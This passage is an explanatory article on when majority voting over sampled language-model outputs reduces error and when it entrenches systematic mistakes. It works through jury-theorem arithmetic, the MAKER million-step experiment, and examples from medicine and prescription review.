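# Majority voting over sampled model outputs in high-stakes decisions: when it reduces error and when it fails

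## What is a vote over model outputs, and what risk is it meant to control?

Majority voting over model outputs means putting the same question to a language model several times, or once to each of several models, and returning the most common final answer. Researchers at Google popularised the method in 2022 as a way to raise scores on arithmetic and commonsense tests. Any single output may be wrong by chance, and a vote makes it less likely that such an output decides the result. This also makes voting appealing for weightier decisions, such as whether a pharmacy should release a prescription.

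A vote can remove only mistakes that vary from one output to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the vote returns that answer, and the unanimity makes it look more certain than a single output would.

### Why a model answers the same question differently

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. As Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, explains, a setting called temperature rescales the probabilities before the draw: values below one concentrate them on the likeliest tokens and values above one spread them out. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the formula. If z(v) is the model's raw score for token v and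 T is the temperature, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over all tokens u.

Suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores one unit higher. The software draws "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing "yes" approaches 100%.

Models usually do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. This can take hundreds of draws, compared with a single draw for a one-word reply. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

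Voting needs this variation, since eight copies of one fixed answer carry no more information than one copy. Too much variation does harm, because a high temperature also produces nonsense. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured this trade-off on four models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two curves. Either the model was right at temperature zero and got steadily worse as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. For some questions that the model got wrong at zero, a little randomness was enough to produce a right answer. But Orly and colleagues counted a question as solved if any one sample was right, whereas a vote succeeds only if the right answer comes up most often.

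Outputs can differ even at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness a designer chooses through sampling from randomness in the underlying computing system. Thinking Machines' article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the system's randomness mainly to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on how many requests a server is processing together. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model picks. When Thinking Machines had a Qwen model write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". These answers differ in wording but don't disagree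 about the fact, and a vote can correct little when outputs vary only in this way.

Users also can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. Anyone voting over that model's outputs may have to accept whatever variation the provider's settings produce.

### The self-consistency procedure

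The best-known form of voting is self-consistency, which uses one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022).

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample n outputs independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and set the reasoning aside. The original software looked for the words "The answer is".
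4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

The procedure returns the most common of the extracted answers a₁ to aₙ, which is the answer a that maximises the number of i for which aᵢ = a.

Suppose a pharmacy's software asks a model whether a patient's blood thinner interacts dangerously with a newly prescribed antibiotic, and samples eight answers. Five are "no dangerous interaction" and three are "dangerous interaction", so self-consistency returns "no dangerous interaction".

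Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because they supposed that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while faulty ones lead to different answers. One of their test questions asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip. The PaLM model answered 40 miles when it took the most likely token at every step. Two sampled chains of reasoning used different arithmetic, and both reached the correct answer of 25 miles.

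The experiments covered four families of models, with 40 samples per question and results averaged over ten runs. The baseline was a single chain of thought at temperature zero. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts.

| Model | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, single answer | StrategyQA, vote |
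|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

For PaLM, the vote removed about two fifths of the errors on GSM8K. It helped the weak models much less, and it did nothing where a model lacked the skill. UL2, for example, scored 0.0 with and without the vote on a task of joining the last letters of four words. Every model also gained less on the yes-or-no questions. A wrong sum can be any number, but wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same, so their votes add up. The smaller gain therefore fits the idea that voting helps when errors scatter, though the two tests differ in other ways too. The drug-interaction question is also yes-or-no, which makes it less favourable for voting.

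These gains came from models that are now long out of date. A 2026 model makes far fewer errors on grade-school arithmetic, so a vote has fewer to remove. The incidental finding that a vote counts answers regardless of the reasoning behind them is still relevant. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, one sampled chain reached the correct "no" using slightly wrong population figures, and its vote counted as much as any other.

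### Resampling, panels and debate

Self-consistency samples one model repeatedly, while a panel has different models vote on the same question, in the hope that models with different training make different mistakes. A developer can also keep one model and reword the question for each vote. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) calls this prompt ensembling. In the 2022 experiments, varying the prompt helped less than resampling. LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K by voting over 40 reorderings of the examples in its prompt, compared with 27.7% by voting over 40 samples.

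In a debate, several copies of a model, or several models, answer separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds before voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats a plain vote as a debate with zero rounds in order to measure the effect of the added communication. With five copies of a Qwen model on seven benchmarks, a single answer averaged 72% accuracy, the plain vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With a Llama model, the figures were 62%, 72.4% and 69.9%. On questions from professional medicine, however, every form of debate beat the vote by one to two points for Qwen, while the vote did better for Llama.

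Theoretical results on debate are also divided. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Choi and colleagues that debate leaves expected correctness unchanged, and a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat majority voting under different assumptions.

For high-stakes decisions, the larger concern is that debate can make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a model that debated with three copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy over the initial vote by about one point in two of the three models tested. It also raised the rate of unanimous error, in which every vote goes to the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points relative to solitary reconsideration. A person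 who sees three matching answers after a debate may be seeing one copy's answer that the other two adopted.

A majority vote returns an answer only if more than half of the votes support it, while a plurality vote returns the answer with more votes than any other. Wang and colleagues call their method a majority vote, but their formula describes a plurality. When only two answers are possible, the two rules give the same result, and neither returns an answer if the votes split 4 to 4. The rules can give different results when there are more possible answers, as in a question about the right dose. If eight samples split 3, 2, 2 and 1 over four doses, a plurality rule returns the dose with three votes, although the other five samples contradict it, and a majority rule returns no answer.

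### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when errors do serious harm and are hard to reverse. Usually, some errors are also more harmful than others. A radiologist who misses a cancer may give it a year to spread, while one who orders a needless biopsy puts a patient through an unpleasant procedure with a small risk of complications. Accuracy, the measure in nearly all the experiments above, gives both errors equal weight, so a system that misses ten cancers has the same accuracy as one that orders ten needless biopsies on the same patients.

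Prescription review has this structure. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions containing 270 known problems. The chatbots found between 45% and 70% of them. On the 33 drug interactions the range was wider, from 30% for ChatGPT and Doubao to 73% for Qwen. The main score counted only missed problems, so it doesn't measure how often a pharmacist would have to check a false alarm. A hospital would need both numbers to weigh the harm from missed interactions, which can cause bleeding, against the time spent on phone calls about false alarms.

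### Random and systematic error

How much a vote can help depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random errors vary from sample to sample on the same question, while systematic errors are mistakes that one or more models repeat on that question.

A model's overall score can stay steady even when its individual answers vary randomly. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question test five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it changed its response on 21% to 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in the meetings where specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses stayed fully consistent when the researchers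 repeated the query. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* calls this kind of agreement under identical conditions repeatability, which is different from correctness.

*Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* includes a question about how much fluid should follow a dose of adrenaline. In English, DeepSeek got it wrong in all three runs and ChatGPT got it right in all three. In Chinese, DeepSeek was right all three times and ChatGPT was wrong twice. A majority vote over three runs of one model would therefore have given the wrong answer for DeepSeek in English and for ChatGPT in Chinese. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old version of ChatGPT.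 It found the fewest problems of the five chatbots they tested, and its scores barely changed when they repeated the test a day later.

Even the order of the options can cause systematic error. Foster had models choose between two actions in a simple game. In a version whose payoffs gave little reason to prefer either, the Gemma 4 model picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies.

### Three uses of the same votes

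The eight samples on the blood thinner and the antibiotic can serve three purposes.

One use of a vote is to choose an answer. If five outputs find no dangerous interaction and three warn of one, the software reports no dangerous interaction, and the pharmacy releases the antibiotic without seeing the three warnings.

The votes can also provide an estimate of confidence. Agreement, the share of votes that went to the winning answer, is five eighths, or 62.5%. Wang and colleagues found that higher agreement went with higher accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. Nowak explains that agreement measures how often a fresh sample would match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true. The sample is also very small. Eight tosses of a fair coin split 5 to 3, in either direction, about 44% of the time, so this vote is hard to distinguish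 from what a model that favors neither answer would produce.

The remaining use of a vote is to decide whether to answer at all. The pharmacy could let the software answer only when at least seven of the eight samples agree. With a 5-to-3 split, the software would either give no answer (abstention) or pass the case to the pharmacist (deferral). Coverage is the share of cases that the system still answers itself. If 150 of 1,000 prescriptions fall short of the threshold, coverage is 85%. The rule can treat the two answers differently. Because a missed interaction is so much worse than a phone call, the pharmacy might defer whenever at least two of the eight samples warn of danger, as three did here. But no threshold on agreement would have stopped DeepSeek's error about the adrenaline, because all three samples gave the same wrong answer.

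## When does voting reduce error?

The central result about majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. It applies to groups, such as juries, that choose between two options by majority. If every member is right more often than wrong, and the members make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom et al., 2020) gives a short proof.

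### The jury theorem with numbers

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and software collects n independent votes, with n odd so that no tie can occur. The chance that exactly k votes are right is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k votes out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so its accuracy is

P(n) = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), with the sum running over all k greater than n/2.

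With p = 0.7 and five votes, exactly three votes are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine votes, it is right 90.1% of the time. The table shows the majority's accuracy for other values.

| Accuracy of one vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
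| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The proof by Shteingart and colleagues looks at what happens when two more votes come in. They can change the result only if the existing votes differ by one. If the right answer is one vote behind, two right votes rescue it, and if it is one vote ahead, two wrong votes overturn it. Writing n as 2m + 1, the net gain in accuracy is

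P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n,m) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^(m+1) (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so each added pair of votes raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. The gains shrink as votes are added. At p = 0.7, going from one vote to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from nine to eleven adds 2.1.

When each vote is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a reliable majority takes a very large number of votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites a standard upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority, exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²), for n independent votes that are each correct with probability p. The bound guarantees an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 87 votes at p = 0.7, but the same guarantee takes about 1,400 votes at p = 0.55.

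### What happens when a premise fails

Voting reduces error only when the individual votes are better than chance. At 40% accuracy, a majority vote of 21 samples is right only 17% of the time, because voting favors the more common answer, which in this case is wrong. Average accuracy can hide this problem. A model may be right on 90% of all prescriptions and still be wrong more often than right on the rare drug combinations where a pharmacist most wants help.

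The votes must also be independent. If nine samples always match, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single sample. Samples from one model are independent in a narrow sense, because the software draws each one without using the others. But they all answer the same question, and a wrong answer from one suggests that the question is hard for this model, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

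Equal accuracy matters mainly for panels of different models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, all independently. A majority of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. The votes would need to be weighted, and here the best model would get more weight than the other two combined.

Shteingart and colleagues also prove that a simple majority is the best way to combine equally accurate votes when both answers are equally likely beforehand. But dangerous drug interactions are much rarer than harmless combinations. If one prescription in 50 has a dangerous interaction, and each vote is right 70% of the time on dangerous and harmless prescriptions alike, then four warnings out of five mean a 21% chance that the danger is real. The majority's verdict of "dangerous" would usually be wrong, although the pharmacist may well still want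 to check the prescription.

### Resampling finds the model's most common answer

The theorem concerns the chance of being right on one question, whereas benchmark scores are averages over many. Three models could all score 70% on a yes-or-no test and respond very differently to voting:

- One has a 70% chance of being right on every question. Nine votes raise its score to 90%.
- One is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its score stays at 70% however many votes it casts.
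- One is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Nine votes bring it to 69%, and with more votes the score sinks towards 50%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič give the general rule, building on a 2024 analysis by Chen and colleagues that divided questions into easy and hard. At fixed settings, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a question. As votes accumulate, each answer's share of them approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of votes if that answer is correct, and approaches 100% if it is incorrect. Accuracy over a set of questions therefore converges to the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

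The right answer can win a vote even if the model gives it in fewer than half of its samples, as long as each wrong answer is less common. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find the correct dose of a drug, and the model gives the right dose in 30% of samples and each of seven wrong doses in 10%. In 100 samples, the right dose gets about 30 votes and each wrong dose about 10, so the right dose wins the plurality more than 99% of the time. A rule that requires an absolute majority would almost never return an answer here.

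Now suppose the model makes the same mistake in 40% of samples, such as reading a daily dose as a single dose. That wrong dose gets about 40 votes in 100 and the right one gets 30, so the wrong dose usually wins, even though the model is right as often as before. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so if a model is right 30% of the time, the majority of nine samples is right only 10% of the time.

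Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the rule on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, taking up to 30 votes per question on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The rule predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a percentage point on average. Voting itself did little to improve accuracy, because the right answer often appeared among the outputs but too rarely to win. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, a single output was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five 34.1%, although at least one of 30 outputs was right on 54.4% of the questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the corresponding figures were 29.7%, 31.3% and 47.1%.

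Wang and colleagues had found much larger gains on GSM8K in 2022. One likely reason is that Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer before the explanation, so most of their models had no chain of thought that could vary between samples. When the models could read earlier answers and revise their own twice, accuracy in teams of five rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was 26.5 points with one other team member and 26.6 with 29, which suggests that most of it came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer. Unlike extra votes, which can only reveal the most common answer, reasoning can change it.

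A similar limit applies when software averages numerical estimates instead of counting identical answers. The average squared error of N pooled estimates is b² + σ²/N, where b is the model's consistent bias on the question and σ² is the variance between its samples. More samples shrink only the variance term. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities in areas such as physics and geography. Bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Averaging 30 estimates raised the share of answers within a factor of ten of the reference value from 31.6% to 33.4%.

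### MAKER: a million steps without an error

The strongest demonstration of voting so far comes from a task in which a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start stacked by size on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes. Earlier tests had asked models to write out the whole solution at once, and success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

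MAKER makes a separate set of model calls for each move. Every call receives the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call includes the full history of the puzzle, so mistakes don't accumulate in a lengthening text.

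For each move the software keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with its mirror image, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote right. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it equals the overall odds that the right answer wins. At p = 0.7 and k = 3, the rule is right 92.7% of the time and uses 6.4 votes on average, while a fixed vote of nine is right 90.1% of the time. The flexible rule does better with fewer votes because it stops early on clear cases and takes more votes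 on close ones.

Small increases in the required lead k greatly reduce error when p is close to one. If the model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

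Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't use extended reasoning, and set k to 3. The first vote on each move used a temperature of zero and later votes a temperature of 0.1. The software discarded any output that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled again instead of trying to repair it. About 10% of outputs longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Few outputs were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, since confused outputs tended to cluster on particular moves.

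The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move took at least three votes, so the run needed more than 3.1 million outputs. The expected cost is approximately c × s × k / (v(2p − 1)), where c is the cost of one output, s the number of steps and v the share of outputs that pass the format and length checks. The first three votes accounted for nearly all the spending, because few moves needed more. The team estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Asking for many moves in each call would make the cost grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because several outputs would have to match on the entire sequence.

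The vote was closest on move 10,241, which took 18 rounds. In two wrong outputs that the team published, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The new positions in the two outputs had disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. The software compared the move and the position together, so it counted the outputs as different answers even though they came from the same misreading. This split the vote for the error, much as the wrong doses above were scattered. A vote on the move alone would have counted the two outputs as the same answer.

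### How far the result carries

MAKER worked because every step was tiny, had one right answer in a known format, and came with all the information needed to find it. On each of more than a million moves, the model gave the right answer more often than any other. Meyerson and colleagues could check this condition beforehand because they knew the correct move in every position. When they ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that they tested the execution of a given plan, not the ability to devise one.

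In a second experiment, the vote covered only part of the process. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 dependent calls. One copy of the model, the driver, tracked four numbers and chose the next operation. Other copies, the workers, did the arithmetic, and the software took a majority of three worker outputs for each operation. A typical worker error was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³², and the vote corrected most of these errors.

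Voting did not cover the driver's outputs, where most of the remaining failures began. Even in a simpler version with exact arithmetic tools, only 21 of the 34 codes produced by runs on one provider's servers were correct, and another 71 runs never finished. Several long runs made the same skip, from round 40 to round 47 of 64. Automatically replacing every wrong arithmetic result with the exact one did not rescue a run in which the driver had lost its place. Voting on the driver's outputs might have caught occasional slips, but a skip that recurs at the same place looks more like a systematic error.

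*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the MAKER work, suggests that similar systems could operate across hospitals, factories and government. Some tasks in these places do resemble a Hanoi move. In a hospital pharmacy, software could use voting to read a patient's weight from a record, convert it to kilograms, or find two drugs in an interaction table. Each of these tasks has a checkable answer, and the hospital could measure the error rate on past records before relying on the vote.

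By contrast, there is no agreed list of tiny steps for deciding whether to give the antibiotic despite the bleeding risk. The decision depends on how ill the patient is, what the alternatives are, and facts that may be missing from the record. There may also be no answer key to confirm that the model's most common answer is right. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model break problems into parts itself, with votes on both the breakdown and the parts. It solved every five-digit multiplication in the test, but multiplication, unlike the antibiotic decision, has a single answer that anyone can check.

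In a long procedure, voting also needs the model's most common answer to be right at every step. If that answer is wrong at even one step, more votes make the whole procedure more likely to fail. MAKER got through a million steps because the most common answer was right at each of them, which is plausible for a uniform puzzle but much less so for a varied set of patients.

### Leading models are still inconsistent

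Even the best models of late 2026 give answers that vary from one try to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on a stricter score for consistency they averaged 85.8% of families. A family counts only if the model answers all four variants correctly in each of four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

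Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots by building each family from an initial question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. These error rates therefore don't represent ordinary easy questions. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the same questions, according to Faisal.

Voting could close the part of the gap that comes from questions a model usually gets right. If a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, it gets four tries in a row right 66% of the time. If each try is a majority vote of five samples, the figure rises to 97%. But voting can't help on a variant that the model misreads every time.

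The published scores don't show how large each part is. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was right on 97.8% of single tries and 92.4% of families. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, where roughly three in ten answers were wrong. The model might always fail one variant out of four in those families, in which case a vote would repeat the failure. But if it were right about 70% of the time on every variant, a majority vote over nine answers would raise its accuracy to 90% or more.

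Much of the gap may be systematic. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, where more reasoning helped far less than on text. If a model misperceives an image, further samples are likely to start from the same misperception.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models trace changes in land use through satellite images, gives more direct evidence. It reports how often each model reached the right conclusion in three separate passes over the same 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, twice on 10, once on 3 and never on 20. A majority vote of three is right when at least two passes are right, so it would have been right on 203 questions.

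| Model | Single pass, average accuracy | Majority of three | Questions wrong in all three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 89.8% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 88.9% | 16 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 84.1% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 67.3% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 39.8% | 84 |

Opus 5.5 gave 76 wrong conclusions, 60 of them on the 20 questions it got wrong in all three passes. Three passes are too few to show that it would always fail on those questions, since a model with an even chance of being right on a question would get it wrong three times in a row one time in eight. A vote of three could have removed at most ten of the 76 errors, one for each question that the model got right twice. Haiku 5.5 would have gained the most of the models in the table, because it got 59 questions right twice and only 24 right once. GPT-6 Luna was just as inconsistent, but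 it got slightly more questions right only once out of three than right twice, so the vote would have lowered its score.

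## When does voting entrench a model's systematic errors?

A vote over many samples returns the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, voting makes an error more likely, because a single sample might have been right and the vote removes most of that chance.

Suppose the pharmacy's model misses one drug interaction in 60% of its samples. With one sample per prescription, the software warns about 40 of every 100 patients who take both drugs. With a majority vote over 21 samples, it warns about 17. Voting also makes the problem harder for the pharmacist to notice, because 40 warnings and 60 clearances for the same two drugs would show that the software is unreliable on that pair.

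### How often voting lowers accuracy

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how majority voting affects accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved gained more than the others lost. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46 points.

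These percentages count a fall from 2% to zero the same as a fall of 47 points. They also result largely from the models' low accuracy. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on most of those it removed whatever chance a single sample had of being right. Voting could lower accuracy on far fewer questions if a model answered 95% of them correctly. Llama is an especially weak example because guessing among four options would already score 25%.

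Ideally, the software would vote only on questions where voting helps. If it could use the correct answers to pick the best number of samples for each question, accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that these ceilings are a few points too high, because the same samples were used to choose the number and to score the result.

Two tests that need little computation and no answer key fell far short of the ceilings. One took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted with 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as voting with 64 samples on every question, but used about a third fewer samples. The other test used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. High entropy suggests doubt, but the test averaged it over about 600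 tokens of reasoning, only one of which is the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. It improved on a plain vote by less than a tenth of a point.

### When the model is checking other work

Language models often judge other models' output, usually with a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared such verdicts with human labels. Each case pairs a research report or the record of a coding session with one requirement, called a rubric, and the model decides whether the work meets it. Six models judged a fifth of the cases nine times each.

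On the coding sessions, nine votes raised the scores of five models by between 0.6 and 4.0 points, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The score of the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, rose by 0.6 points with three votes and then declined, ending 3.6 points below a single vote. Peng and colleagues split its cases according to whether it was usually right or usually wrong. On the 80.2% that it usually judged correctly, voting pushed accuracy towards 100%. The rest moved the other way:

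| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 19.8% of rubrics usually judged wrongly | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The final zero is guaranteed because the same nine votes defined the groups and produced the last column, and a case with fewer than five right votes can't win a majority of nine. The first figure is the informative one. On nearly a fifth of the rubrics, the model was wrong in about nine samples out of ten, so most of these errors were systematic before voting.

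*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) reports a much larger drop, but voting can explain only part of it. Models graded worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions used the usual steps, and others used valid but unusual ones, such as first doubling both sides. For each solution, the model had to judge whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid, and where the first error occurred. On the unusual solutions, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.30% of the time with a single reply and 32.04% with a majority vote of seven. The accuracy of two other models fell by similar amounts.

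GPT-OSS 20B lost 44 percentage points with voting, but on a yes-or-no question, seven independent votes can lower accuracy by at most 18 points, from 26% for a single sample to 8% for the majority. The single replies used the most likely token at every step, whereas the votes used random samples at a temperature of 0.3, so the samples must have been much less accurate than the single replies. Voting raised some other scores, and the same model located the first error in 35.07% of the unusual solutions with a vote, up from 24.07% without one.

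Voting helped more once a model had learned the task. After training on 27,000 graded solutions, Qwen3-14B located the first error in 44.91% of the unusual solutions with a single reply and in 81.67% with a vote. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting can help a model apply a sound rule for judging solutions more consistently, but can't provide the rule if the model lacks one.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

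A majority vote can be correct even when many samples are wrong, as long as the wrong samples give different answers, but it fails when they give the same one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether extended reasoning affects how often wrong samples agree. Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the trained weights. The 8-billion and 32-billion parameter versions were each run in both modes, with eight samples per question on five tests.

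The measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random from the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), with the sum running over all wrong answers a.

The index is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same. If five of eight samples are wrong and four of those five agree, it is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Althoubi averaged the index over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

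| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

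Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, ten increases would occur by chance once in 1,024 tries, but these comparisons aren't fully independent. On the mathematics tests, the models also produced far fewer distinct answers with reasoning on. The 8-billion-parameter version gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off.

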